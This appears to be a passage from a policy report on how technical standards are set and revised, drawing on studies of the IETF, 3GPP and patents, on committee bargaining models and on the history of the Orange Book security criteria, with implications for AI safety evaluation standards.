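RFCs that replace earlier ones have an advantage in adoption, and they usually update protocols that people already use. When the IETF revises its own work, the new version keeps those users, which extends the life of the original design even if much of the text changes.

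### Alliances outside the committee

Companies can also build support for a proposal before a committee sees it. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the international specifications for mobile phone networks, and its members include competing equipment makers. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) examined how firms gain influence there. Many of these firms also belong to outside consortia, groups of companies that develop or promote particular technologies together.

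Leiponen followed firms over time and found that those in outside technical consortia contributed significantly more to new 3GPP specifications. Firms that became central in the technical committees could then shape the standards further through change requests, formal proposals to amend a specification in progress.

A firm that helps write the first version of a standard may also gain a strong position in the committee that revises it. If so, open revision would not automatically dilute the firm's influence, because the firm would be among those making the revisions.

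The results do not show how much of this influence comes from the alliances and how much comes from better ideas, because firms choose which consortia to join. A firm with strong technology has more reason to join one and more to contribute afterwards. Greater influence also does not necessarily mean greater profit.

AI developers could use a similar route. A company could agree on the main categories of risk with its peers in an industry consortium, then bring a joint draft to a formal standards body, where the draft would already have several supporters. Those supporters could also help secure the commitments to provide experts that a new ISO/IEC proposal needs.

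### Whether arriving first matters

Simcoe, Khare, McQuistin and their colleagues studied drafts but did not measure whether each draft was the first on its subject. The best evidence on open committees therefore provides a good deal of information about well-known authors but little about early ones.

McQuistin and colleagues found that new protocols were more likely to succeed when no established protocol already did the same job (p = 0.039), which fits the idea that coming first helps. But they tested almost 50 features and counted p-values up to 0.1 as significant, so we would expect about five significant results by chance alone. The finding also concerns use after publication rather than a committee's choice of draft, and a protocol without a rival may succeed simply because it meets an unmet need.

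Simcoe and Waguespack also found that drafts submitted longer before the next IETF meeting were more likely to be published. Their estimates imply that an individual draft submitted 60 days before a meeting had a chance of publication about 5 percentage points higher than one submitted 20 days before. For working group drafts, the difference was about 15 points. Early drafts may have done better because readers had more time, or because authors who finish well before a deadline are more careful. The estimates concern how long before a meeting a draft arrived, not whether it arrived before a rival draft.

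The IETF's records would allow a more direct test, because they include submission dates and show which drafts replaced others. Researchers could group drafts that tried to solve the same problem and count how often working groups adopted the earliest one. If three rival drafts were equally good and order made no difference, the first would be adopted about a third of the time.

It would be hard to test whether arriving first helps a draft win adoption, because the test would need an accident like "et al" that changed the order of arrival without changing the authors. Without one, a high success rate for first drafts might only show that experienced engineers move faster. Emails and submission dates also miss private conversations. Perkins and colleagues list agenda setting and informal coordination among the things hardest to observe, and quote an older book's remark about "many fine lunches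 and dinners".

A further difficulty is that working groups often commission the drafts they later adopt, so a draft may arrive first because the group had already chosen its author. In such cases, the group made the important decision before there was any draft to record.

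## What contributors earn when their work becomes the standard

Companies pay for the years of engineers' time it takes to get a draft through a committee. *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations* (Rysman and Simcoe, 2008) cites an estimate that IBM spent $500 million developing standards in 2005, about 8.5% of its research and development budget. The paper adds that it is often hard to say what such companies get in return.

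The main studies use stand-ins for earnings, such as how often later inventors cite a firm's patents. They also cover firms that took part in a standard at any stage, so they test a broader claim than the one about first versions.

### How a standard can pay

The most direct return is a licence fee. The owner of an essential patent can charge everyone who implements the standard, but has usually promised to keep the terms reasonable. In *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*, Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011) cited an estimate that makers of phones using W-CDMA, the most successful 3G mobile standard, typically paid about 12% of a phone's wholesale price in licence fees. Those with a reasonably strong patent portfolio paid about 8%, because they could trade licences with other owners. On a $200 phone, that is $16 instead of $24, so essential patents save a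 company money even if it never collects a fee.

Some companies earn most of their income from patent licensing fees. InterDigital stopped manufacturing in 1999 and became a developer and licensor of technology. It declared 43% of its patents in the relevant fields essential to W-CDMA, while Nokia, then the largest phone maker, declared 3% of its own. Manufacturers often care more about being free to sell their products than about fees.

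A contributor can also avoid redesigning its products. In early 1998 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had to choose a radio technology for 3G phones. Nokia and Ericsson backed a design largely the same as the one Japan had selected, and both were already working on test systems for Japan's largest operator. Alcatel and Siemens, which had no part in the Japanese work at the time, backed a different design and lost. Nokia and Ericsson could presumably keep developing their existing design, while the losing side had to switch. Bekkers and colleagues did not estimate how much this was worth.

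Engineers who help write a specification understand it before it is final, so their company can start building sooner and reach the market earlier. Open committees narrow this lead by publishing drafts, but companies that only read the drafts know less about which parts the committee is likely to change.

Other companies make their money on products that work with the standard. Qualcomm, which developed the radio technique underlying W-CDMA, earned 38% of worldwide revenue from baseband chips, which connect phones to the network. Some of that revenue came from good chip design, so the figure doesn't show how much came from the standard.

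Finally, a company that helps write a standard may gain a reputation for competence among customers and investors. This gain is the hardest to isolate, because competent companies are also more likely to be given a role in writing standards.

### Endorsement or selection

Each patent lists earlier inventions related to it, so a patent that many later ones cite is probably important. Other researchers have found that heavily cited patents also tend to be worth more to their owners. Rysman and Simcoe collected 724 US patents that companies had disclosed to four standards bodies, including the IETF, as possibly relevant to a proposed standard. These patents had received about 22 citations each, compared with 10 for randomly chosen patents from the same year and technical field.

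The gap could mean that a standards body's endorsement makes a technology more valuable. It could also mean that committees pick technologies that would have done well anyway. The two sides in a well-known American case argued over this question. The Federal Trade Commission accused the chip designer Rambus of gaining market power by hiding its patents from a standards committee. Rambus replied that its technology was better and that the committee would have chosen it even if it had known about the patents.

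To separate the two explanations, Rysman and Simcoe compared each patent's citations before and after its disclosure, adjusting for the patent's age and general changes in citation rates. Citations rose by 19%. When they left out the two years before disclosure, when people may already have guessed the committee's choice, the rise was 47%. In a further comparison, selection accounted for about 80% of the citation gap between disclosed and average patents, and disclosure for about 20%.

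Even the 20% may not all be due to the standard. Citations began to rise about two years before disclosure, possibly because committees choose technologies that are just taking off. But if rivals expected the decision and started to build on the technology early, the estimate is too low. Citations showed no clear trend in the three years before the rise began, which is somewhat reassuring. Publicity could also attract citations without making a patent more valuable. Companies' citations of their own patents rose by a similar amount, which publicity cannot easily explain, but that increase was not statistically significant.

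In the same study, the average citation of a patent disclosed to a standards body came 5.0 years after the patent was granted, compared with 4.2 years for ordinary patents. Technologies that companies bring to standards bodies seem to stay useful for longer, although this comparison does not show whether endorsement extends their useful life or longer-lasting technologies are more likely to be selected.

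### Merit or presence

Rysman and Simcoe's results suggest that committees mostly pick good technology. Bekkers and colleagues asked whether a company's presence in the committee also matters. They compared 752 US patents that their owners had declared essential to W-CDMA with 9,562 undeclared patents from the same period and technical fields. They measured merit by citations and involvement by the number of 3GPP work items each owner had supported. A work item is a project to add a feature, and at least four firms must back it.

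Citations and involvement both mattered, but involvement mattered more. In a comparison using almost all the patents, an increase of one standard deviation in citations went with about 35% higher odds that the owner had declared the patent essential. The same increase in work items went with roughly double the odds. When the researchers also accounted for company size and research spending, which they could do for only about half the patents, the odds were about 34% higher for citations and 76% higher for work items.

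Selection is a serious problem here too. A company with strong radio technology has more reason to support work items and more patents that fit the resulting standard. Bekkers and colleagues acknowledged that work items might partly reflect technical ability, so they repeated the test using voting weight at ETSI, which depends on telecoms revenue. Involvement was still the stronger predictor. But companies with more revenue can also afford better laboratories and more patent lawyers, so the second test does not resolve the selection problem. ETSI also does not check whether declared patents are really essential, and the most active companies may simply declare more of them.

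Qualcomm is the main exception. It owned 208 of the 752 patents, more than anyone else, although it was not an active participant when ETSI chose the technology. Its essential patents drew about three times as many citations as the average patent of the same age. With Qualcomm removed from the data, merit mattered less and involvement mattered more. A company with an outstanding invention may not need a seat on the committee, but most of the other companies probably benefited from one.

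### Patents filed just before a meeting

*Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2015) examines when companies filed the patents they later declared essential to W-CDMA and its successor, LTE. The figures here come from the version of the study in Kang's doctoral thesis, *Patents in Standards and Innovation* (2014). It covers 77 meetings of the 3GPP group responsible for the radio link between 1999 and 2010, with 939 participants from 53 firms. The table shows how many of these patents companies filed per week.

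| Time of filing | Inventors who attended the meeting | Their colleagues at home | Firms that sent nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days before a meeting | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| During a meeting | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Between meetings | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Inventors who attended a meeting filed patents at more than three times their usual rate in the week before it. Firms that sent nobody kept to roughly their usual rate that week, then doubled it during the meeting. Kang's explanation is that 3GPP published the participants' proposals electronically, so absent firms could combine other people's ideas and file patents on the results.

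Among about 14,500 patents by people who had attended at least one meeting, those filed in the week before a meeting had about 70% higher odds of becoming essential. Filing during a meeting made no clear difference. Attendees' essential patents drew fewer citations if filed just before or during a meeting than if filed at other times. Kang and Bekkers concluded that many companies patent technology of low merit and then send the inventors to negotiate it into the standard.

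Everyone in the comparison of 14,500 patents had attended meetings, so a general difference between participants and outsiders cannot explain the result. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Publication can destroy the right to a patent, so an engineer with a genuine solution has to file before presenting it, which makes a meeting a natural deadline. Patents written for a particular meeting are also closer to the standard's subject than an inventor's other work, so more of them would become essential even without any bargaining.

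The lower citation counts are the best evidence against the innocent explanation, but they are low only relative to other essential patents. Essential patents from all three periods drew more citations than comparable non-essential ones. The working paper *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards* (2013) argued that these inventions benefit only their owners and impose unnecessary costs on the public, which is a stronger claim than the citations can support.

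The practice was most common among companies that also made equipment and among the suppliers that had dominated the previous standard, GSM. These suppliers were experienced in committee work, so an early role in one standard may have helped them with the next. But dominating GSM did not protect their sales. By 2011 Samsung and LG, which had hardly been active on the world market a decade earlier, were second and third in mobile phones, and Huawei was second in network equipment.

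### What start-ups gain by turning up

Start-ups offer a different kind of test because they usually have few patents and no market position to defend. In *Scanning the Commons?*, Waguespack and Fleming (2009) studied whether venture-backed networking and data communications start-ups that took part in the IETF were more likely to go public or find a buyer, the two events that let investors cash in.

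They were, and the researchers then separated four ways of taking part: winning the IETF's endorsement for a technology, developing one openly there whether or not it was endorsed, attending meetings, and having staff in leadership positions. Attendance had the strongest effect. Leadership positions helped start-ups that already attended a lot. Endorsement made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for attendance.

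The start-ups seem to have gained from attending the meetings, where they could learn what larger companies were planning and meet possible buyers. A firm could get that benefit without helping to write the standard, which counts against the idea that contributors profit because their own draft becomes the standard.

Selection could work in two ways. A start-up with good prospects can better afford to send people to three meetings a year, and a prominent investor may both choose better companies and push them to attend. Waguespack and Fleming tried to account for this with instrumental variables, which must affect attendance but have no other influence on success. The results held up, but they depend on that assumption, which nobody can fully test. Waguespack and Fleming also found signs that prominent venture capitalists helped partly by steering their companies towards the IETF. If so,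 some of the apparent effect of the investors' reputation comes from taking part.

Together with Rysman and Simcoe's estimate, this suggests that selection explains much of what contributors appear to gain, and that the rest comes as much from being present as from being an author.

### Gains from evaluation standards

Patents are the best-documented way contributors earn from standards, but they matter little for safety tests. A European Commission study of eleven large standards bodies, cited by Bekkers and colleagues, found that patent claims were concentrated in telecoms. Seven telecoms standards had well over 100 declared patents each, while standards outside information and communications technology had few.

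An AI company could gain if regulators built a rule on its framework, most obviously through lower compliance costs. Suppose a rule requires six tests that each cost $1 million to develop, and one developer already runs five while a rival runs two. The rule would cost the first developer $1 million and the rival $4 million. The $3 million advantage would not recur, because both would then have all six tests. It would matter little to the largest AI companies but a good deal to a small one, unless the law exempts small developers from the costliest duties.

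A company that publishes an early safety framework still has to work to meet the later standard, and it may not control which risks the standard lists. In 2026 OpenAI wrote a new framework in the European code's terms, which include harmful manipulation, even though the company had dropped persuasion from its own list.

The second possible gain is a test that suits the contributor's products. Whoever drafts a test decides what kind of system it assumes and what counts as a pass. Engineers naturally write tests for the models they have, so a company that sells a chatbot may propose typed questions and answers, which would miss much of what a rival's software agent can do. The rival would then have to adapt a procedure that already fits the chatbot. This could happen without bad faith, much as a meeting deadline could explain some just-in-time patents. Unlike an essential patent, which keeps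 its value for as long as people use the standard, a favourable test loses its value when the company's products change.

Evaluators and test vendors could also gain through contracts. If a rule names a particular test, developers may prefer to hire the organisation that wrote the test, because it has trained staff and a record of past results. Competitors can learn a published procedure fairly quickly, but they cannot copy secret questions, and test makers often keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. If a rule depends on one organisation's secret questions, that organisation has something close to an essential patent, without the usual promise to license it on reasonable terms.

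These three gains are inferred rather than measured. None of the four studies covers AI, and the size of any such gain in 2025 or 2026 is unknown. Most of the drafting and adoption records that a comparable study would need are missing, and AI companies do not have to publish what they spend on compliance.

A useful study would borrow Rysman and Simcoe's method. Researchers could compare developers' testing costs before and after a rule took effect, according to how closely each company's earlier framework matched the rule. But there are only a few large developers, and those with the earliest frameworks are also among the richest, so it would be hard to attribute a difference between them and the rest to the rule.

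### When others use the result free

The opposing case is that contributors bear the burden of a standard and everyone else benefits. Membership fees are the smaller part of that burden. In 2008 ETSI charged its largest members €154,720 a year, a tiny fraction of IBM's spending. Contributors give up more in engineers' time and patent rights. A patent owner that promises to license on reasonable terms can no longer refuse a competitor or charge whatever it likes. Early disclosure can also reveal a firm's research plans and give rivals time to design around its patent.

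The telecoms evidence partly fits this case. Absent firms filed patents on ideas that others had brought to 3GPP, but these patents were no more likely than usual to become essential. Apple entered the phone market with the iPhone years after others had written the 3G standard, but it did not get the technology entirely free, since Nokia sued it for infringing essential patents. Licence fees exist partly to make latecomers pay their share.

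Safety standards lack that remedy. If a company spends heavily on a test for cyberattack skills and then publishes it, rivals can use the test without paying to develop their own. The company may also have restricted itself, as OpenAI did in 2023 with its limit on persuasive models. A competitor without a framework could have released such a model freely.

Once a binding rule requires every large developer to run the tests, the early contributor no longer bears the cost alone, and its rivals have more catching up to do. A company that has already paid for its tests therefore has a commercial reason to want them made compulsory, even if it began them purely for safety. Before a rule exists, companies have less incentive to contribute and may wait for someone else to do the work. That is one argument for governments to supply or commission first drafts themselves, as the UK did with its cyber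 security code and the European Commission with the code of practice.

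## Why committees are slow to revise what they have adopted

A committee can change a standard it has adopted, but members who have built products or tests around the first version have a reason to resist, and a consensus rule gives their resistance weight. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) provides the most useful model of how such disputes slow a committee down. The model describes the choice of a first standard, so it needs some adapting to explain revisions.

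### Why members hold out

In the model, each committee member sponsors a proposal, and the committee can adopt only one. Each member spends some time and money on every round of talks, and each round gives everyone a chance to improve their proposal. The member with the best proposal then offers it to the others, with concessions if necessary. If anyone refuses, the committee goes to another round.

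Four quantities decide how long this takes:

- q is the quality of a proposal, meaning its value to every member regardless of who wrote it.
- ω is the private benefit of winning, such as licence fees or not having to redesign a product.
- γ is the efficiency of concessions, meaning the share of what a concession costs the giver that reaches the receiver. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Q is the threshold, the lowest quality that the committee will adopt.

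Suppose there are two members, and let W be what each can expect to gain from carrying on, after costs. In the simplest case, the loser accepts a proposal with a concession of b if

q + γb ≥ W,

and the winner is willing to offer that concession if

q + ω − b ≥ W.

Q is the lowest quality at which both can be true.

For example, suppose the best new proposal in each round is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. Each member loses 2 points per round, and winning is worth an extra 70. If concessions were as good as cash (γ = 1), the committee would adopt the first proposal to score 80 or more, which would take five rounds on average. This is also the best policy for the two members together. At 80, another round has a one-in-five chance of producing something better, by 10 points on average, so each member's expected gain is 2 points, equal to the loss from holding the round.

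Now suppose that only half of each concession reaches the loser, and a proposal scoring 82 arrives. Waiting is worth about 107 to each member. The loser would get 82 from the proposal and needs another 25 to match that, so the winner would have to give up 50. That would leave the winner with 82 + 70 − 50 = 102, so both prefer to wait. The threshold rises to about 84 and the average wait to six rounds. If only a quarter of each concession reaches the loser, the threshold is about 87 and the average wait is eight rounds.

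In Simcoe's model, committees wait too long only when winning brings a private benefit and concessions are worth less to the side receiving them than to the side making them. If either condition is missing, they wait only as long as is worthwhile. The extra delay improves the standard, but not by enough to justify the wait. Delays grow as concessions lose more of their value and, under fairly broad conditions, as the private benefit of winning rises.

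### The test on internet standards

Simcoe tested these predictions on 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. As the internet became commercial during this period, the share of IETF participants from private companies grew from about half to more than 80%. One committee, on instant messaging, received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL while the two were competing for that market.

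Simcoe measured private interest by the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of commercial addresses among the email domains on a working group's mailing list in the year before a draft arrived. Simply comparing this share with delays could mislead, because commercial subjects might also be technically harder. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's non-binding documents as a control. They go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. On average, standards took 774 days and non-binding documents took 595.

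In the June 2010 version of the article, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 7.8 more days of delay for standards, relative to non-binding documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the decade, which implies a delay of about eight months.

The eight-month figure is the delay in standards relative to non-binding documents. As participation rose by a point, standards took about 4.5 days longer and non-binding documents took 3.3 days less. The figure therefore assumes that standards would also have sped up if nobody had been fighting over them. Without that assumption, the delay in standards is four to five months.

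Other versions of the comparison gave estimates of 4.2 to 12.3 days per point. Comparing only documents from the same working group, which removes lasting differences between committees, gave 5.4. The 12.3 estimate corrects for authors who moved controversial proposals onto the non-binding track. For that correction, Simcoe guessed each draft's original purpose from how often its first version used formal requirement words such as "must" and "shall". The 12.3 estimate is much less precise than the others, but all of them point in the same direction.

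The results on concessions are weaker. The gap between standards and non-binding documents was about five months longer when an author came from a university or non-profit organisation. Simcoe's explanation is that such authors usually work on only one or two standards, so they cannot offer a company a favour in another committee. In the comparison within working groups, the gap shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant.

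Commercial participation considerably slowed internet standards for applications, where companies were launching new products. It had much less effect on the lower-level protocols that carry the data, many of which researchers had settled before the companies arrived. Early contributors may therefore find it easiest to get a first version adopted while little money depends on it, and the bargaining may be harder when somebody later wants to change it.

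Commercial conflict cannot explain all of the later slowdown. McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020, an increase of almost two years. Private-sector participation was already above 80% in 2001, so even a rise to 100% would have added only about five months at Simcoe's rate. Most of the time is spent in working groups. In Huitema's sample of documents from 2018, the average document took three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group.

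### From adoption to revision

When a committee is choosing its first standard, failure to agree leaves everyone without one, so all members have some reason to compromise. In a revision, the old standard stays in force while they argue. Members who like it lose nothing by waiting, which should make them harder to persuade.

Take a committee of ten that is considering a change to its standard. The change would bring nine members 10 each and cost the tenth 30, perhaps because the tenth supplied the first version and has built its products around it. The committee as a whole would gain 90 − 30 = 60. Under a strict consensus rule, the nine must compensate the tenth, and whether they can afford to depends on the efficiency of concessions:

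| Share of each concession that reaches the tenth member | Cost of delivering 30 | Left from the gain of 90 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 60 | Passes |
| Half | 60 | 30 | Passes |
| A third | 90 | 0 | Break-even |
| A quarter | 120 | −30 | Fails |

The last case is lock-in, and it needs only one determined member.

Concessions in standards committees are often inefficient. Standards bodies discourage cash payments, partly for fear of competition law, so members offer technical compromises or cheaper patent licences instead. For example, a committee might win over a member who opposes the new version by keeping that member's old method as an option. Everyone else then has to support two methods, which may burden them far more than it helps that member.

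Real committees are usually less strict than the model. The IETF asks only for "rough consensus", and in formal votes at ISO and IEC one opponent out of ten cannot stop a draft, so the other nine could pass the change without compensating anyone. But if the same total loss of 30 is split among three members, who lose 10 each while the other seven gain 10 each, those three can block the change because more than a quarter of the votes are against it.

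Some types of revision also require more compensation than others. An extension takes nothing away from anyone, although everyone may have to pay for an extra test. Redefinition can make a member's existing tests useless, and replacement can do this to several members at once. If committees revise slowly because of bargaining, extensions should be common and replacements rare.

### How often standards change

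The best counts come from information and communications technology. *Essential patents and standard dynamics* (Baron, Pohlmann and Blind, 2016) distinguishes upgrades, where a new version succeeds the old one, from replacements, where a standards body withdraws a standard without a direct successor. An earlier version of the study gives detailed figures for 3,551 standards that ISO, IEC and other international bodies issued between 1988 and 2008, and follows them until 2010.

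The standards bodies withdrew 1,709 versions in that time, replacing about 1,340 with new versions and leaving 367 without a successor. In an average year, about 3.7% of the standards received a new version and 1% were withdrawn without one. At those rates, nearly four out of five standards would stay unchanged over any five-year period.

Versions of standards with at least one essential patent gave way to a new version or disappeared at a rate more than 40% higher than other versions, but the standards themselves were 60% less likely to be replaced. Baron and colleagues argued that a patent owner gains from improving a standard that contains its patent and loses if a new standard leaves the patent out. Regular upgrades could also keep a standard from becoming obsolete, but accounting for them reduced the 60% only to about 56%. The researchers thought patent owners' resistance to radical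 change might explain some of the rest.

This evidence is only correlational. Important standards may attract both patents and frequent updates, and companies may prefer to declare patents on standards that they expect to last. Patents beyond the first also made no clear difference to replacement. Safety standards contain few patents, so the 60% figure does not apply to them. But a company whose tests fit the first version of a safety standard has a similar interest in upgrades that keep that version's categories.

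Some of the findings suggest that committees do not simply defend old choices. A standard became more likely to be replaced as it aged in a field where inventors were filing many new patents, and also after a standard it relied on changed. However, committees tended to upgrade a standard rather than replace it when many other standards referred to it, as we would expect from Arthur's model of increasing returns.

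More than 30% of the documents the IETF published in 2020 updated or replaced an earlier one, according to McQuistin and colleagues, and the share had slowly grown since 2001. Revision is therefore a large part of a mature committee's work, although this figure does not measure how many old documents ever change.

ISO requires its committees to review every standard at least every five years, and lighter publications such as Publicly Available Specifications at least every three, as it explained in the OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*. National bodies report whether their country uses the standard and whether it needs changing. ISO proposes withdrawal if fewer than five countries use it. Because so few members answered, ISO made voting compulsory in 2016 for a committee's participating members. The quality of the answers still depends on how well each national body consults the people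 who use the standard.

A review can easily end with no change. ISO still lists its standard for ALGOL 60, a programming language from 1960, as confirmed, while it has withdrawn successive editions of the standard for Fortran, which people still use. Confirmation may therefore mean only that nobody cares enough to revise a text, though it can also mean that users are satisfied. The 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard, passed a review unchanged, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check*. BSI's *Standards Revision & Transition*, a page from the British standards body, lists ISO 9001 among the standards under revision.

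The table sorts these counts by the three kinds of revision.

| What the source counts | How often | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a technology standard (Baron and colleagues) | About 3.7% of standards a year | Extension or redefinition |
| Technology standard withdrawn with no successor (Baron and colleagues) | About 1% a year | Replacement, or simple abandonment |
| IETF document that updates or replaces an earlier one (McQuistin and colleagues) | Over 30% of new documents in 2020 | Updates are mostly extensions; replacements may be any of the three |
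| ISO review (OECD) | At least every five years | None if members confirm the standard; otherwise any of the three |

Upgrades outnumber replacements by almost four to one. This fits the bargaining account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most standards need only small repairs. For example, the 2000 edition of the MPEG-2 video standard, one of the upgrades, mainly gathered corrections and amendments to the 1996 text. Equipment built to the new edition worked with discs and players made for the old one.

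None of these counts separates extension from redefinition, a difference that is only visible in the texts themselves.

### The case for stability

Committees revise standards slowly partly because users want them to. A standard is a point of reference, so it has to stay reasonably stable even as technology changes. The book that contains *Internet Addressing Standards* (Vrancken, Kaart and Soares, 2008) is about this tension. People train staff, write contracts and build equipment around a standard, and each change makes some of that work obsolete. The Open Data Institute's *Update or Retire*, a guide for people who maintain data standards, warns that a change can also affect laws and policies, and that some users may have to spend money to keep up.

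Many of these users have no seat on the committee. In the example of the ten members, the change was worth 60 to the committee as a whole. If 50 outside organisations each had to spend 2 to adapt, they would spend 100 in total, and the tenth member would be right to block the change, even if its reasons were selfish. A committee that revises easily may benefit its members at the expense of the standard's other users.

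Baron and colleagues made a related argument about patents. Frequent upgrades and rare replacements give users steady improvements to a base they can rely on, which encourages them to invest in it. But a committee can end up tied to an old design when a much better one exists.

Slow procedures also give a standard some of its authority. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) argues that accredited standards bodies owe much of their legitimacy to open consensus, because it lets adopters expect broad support and reasonable quality. Companies that want to move faster can form a consortium, as Ericsson, Intel, IBM, Nokia and Toshiba did for Bluetooth. A small group agrees more easily, but the authority of its standard then depends on its members' influence.

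There is also some evidence that slower standards are better. In earlier drafts of his study, Simcoe found that IETF standards that took longer to produce received more citations from later documents, but that non-binding documents showed no such pattern. This fits the model, in which a committee that holds out ends up with a higher threshold. But important standards probably attract both longer arguments and more citations.

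The case for stability is weaker for safety standards. In Simcoe's model, committee members lose by waiting, which pushes them towards a deal. But if a committee is slow to add a new danger to a list of AI risks, most of the harm falls on the public, while developers save the cost of a test. Developers would therefore have less reason to settle than the companies that wanted a working internet protocol.

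Committees agree most easily on revisions that extend a standard, such as adding a new danger. Redefining a poorly defined category is more likely to meet opposition from members whose tests fit the old definition.

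## Security evaluation categories that lasted and categories that were changed

Three schemes in computer security have histories long enough to compare their successive versions. They are the US military's Orange Book of 1983, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws, and the OWASP Top 10, a list of common risks to websites. Because there are only three cases and they were hand-picked, they can show what happened to particular categories and why, but not how often original categories survive.

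### How the Orange Book came to be about secrecy

In October 1967 the US Department of Defense set up a task force on protecting classified information in computers that many people used at once. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report after the task force's chair, Willis Ware, concluded that the technology of the time could not keep secrets safe on a machine open to people without security clearance. Everything in the report could be found in a good technical library, but the department classified it, partly because readers might take it as a sign of future policy.

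Two people who worked on the Orange Book later wrote its history. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) draws on public records and Lipner's time as a security engineer in the 1970s and 1980s. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* is a personal account by Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book. Both had a stake in the project but judge it differently, which makes the points they agree on more credible.

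The Air Force wanted staff with different clearances to share one computer, so researchers concentrated on "mandatory" controls. Under these, the system compares a user's clearance with a label on each file, and the user cannot override the result. Under the weaker "discretionary" controls, users decide whom to share their files with.

In 1978 a panel at a government workshop proposed eight scales of security, one of which included protection against denial of service, meaning attacks that stop legitimate users from working. A year later Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a government-funded research centre, turned the panel's work into seven levels and still gave denial of service nearly a page.

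The Orange Book had no explicit requirements for availability. Schaefer recalled having to defend this gap to other agencies on the grounds that the field was still mostly at the research stage and that common techniques for keeping systems running could open hidden channels for leaking secrets. Its writers knew about the omission and gave priority to secrecy. When the Department of Defense (1985) reissued the book as a military standard, the introduction still put particular emphasis on preventing disclosure.

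### Seven classes, built to resist change

A MITRE report by Anne-Marie Claybrook proposed arranging the requirements as a menu, from which developers would choose the features and checks that suited each product's use. Roger Schell, deputy director of the Pentagon's new computer security centre, successfully argued instead for a short ladder of classes in strict order. He said that procurement officers knew how to buy things but not how to compare technical designs.

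The group then chose labels to prevent later tampering with the ranking. Dan Edwards, another author, borrowed the style of bond ratings, with letters for the main divisions and numbers counting upwards within each. Since B1 was already the lowest class in division B, nobody could later add a weaker one beneath it. The table shows the classes, the closest levels in the two schemes that followed, and the number of evaluations Lipner recorded in each class.

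| Orange Book class | Main requirement | European level (1991) | Common Criteria level | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that fail the rest | E0 | None | None listed |
| C1 | Users can protect their own files | E1 | EAL2 | 1 |
| C2 | Also logs what each person does | E2 | EAL3 | 32 |
| B1 | Mandatory controls using labels | E3 | EAL4 | 28 |
| B2 | Controls cover the whole system, including hidden channels | E4 | EAL5 | 6 |
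| B3 | Small, isolated security core | E5 | EAL6 | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | E6 | EAL7 | 4 |

The first public draft of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria came out in May 1982, and comments from industry and government filled file drawers. In response, the document was reorganised, vague wording was replaced and guidance was added. It kept its ranked series of classes but dropped a planned class above A1, which required proof that the finished program matched its design, because nobody could yet do this. One agency later insisted on a new class, C3, to fit its own policy, but the 1985 edition did not include it.

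By then the authors had learned from trial evaluations that some requirements were wrong. The centre's managers refused to reopen the text after August 1983 because they were trying to get the military services and other agencies to accept the existing wording as a standard. "Defending criteria we knew to be flawed was a painful and bitter pill," Schaefer wrote. In 1985 the Department of Defense invited proposals for revision and promised regular formal reviews, but it published no later edition.

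### How the classes changed while the text stood still

The classes changed even though the text was frozen. Evaluators had to decide what phrases such as "named objects" meant for each product, and the authors they asked often disagreed with one another. The centre began to treat each decision like a legal precedent. According to Schaefer, these interpretations always seemed to add requirements, and people called the result "criteria creep".

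Documentation requirements, for example, changed without any revision to the Orange Book, so a count of new editions would miss the change. The book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much more, arguing that they could not otherwise understand the systems. Vendors hired people to write documents that only the evaluators used. Evaluators and vendors argued over the criteria in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

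Reaching a single interpretation could take weeks to years. Some vendors abandoned products because the hardware became obsolete before the evaluators finished.

### Whether the early contributors gained

Several computer companies had advised on the drafts, and their staff thought they knew what a product would need to pass. The 1982 draft named IBM's security add-on RACF as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 RACF received only C1, while a competing product, ACF2, received C2. Lipner remembered the problem as a failure to clear old data from reused storage. Schaefer blamed a feature that let customers switch off the security log.

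Systems in the higher classes sold badly. C2 and B1 were expected to be stepping stones, and B1 was nicknamed "training wheels". Yet 60 of the 76 evaluations (a total that includes repeat evaluations of the same products) were in those two classes. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email, a system built on the underlying security model proved almost unusable. Digital Equipment, where Lipner worked when he reviewed the drafts, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 for lack of a market.

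Being the only vendor with a product in a security class could bring no commercial advantage. When Honeywell's Multics was the only operating system rated B2, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force specify B2 because only one company could have competed for the contract.

Government policy helped the lower security classes. A 1987 rule required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92", and evaluations rose to 17 in 1994. Most large vendors had their ordinary operating systems rated C2, so agencies bought C2 products almost by default. C2 spread furthest of all the classes, in large part because of the purchasing rule.

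### Europe adds integrity and availability

The American scheme accepted only US vendors, so other governments wrote their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined theirs in the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. It defined security as confidentiality, integrity and availability, which meant preventing people from reading, altering or withholding information without permission. Integrity and availability went well beyond the Orange Book's emphasis on confidentiality.

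ITSEC also separated what a product does from how much confidence an evaluator has in it. A vendor could choose any set of security functions, then seek a level from E0 to E6 for the quality of the evidence. This was close to the menu rejected in 1982 during the drafting of the Orange Book.

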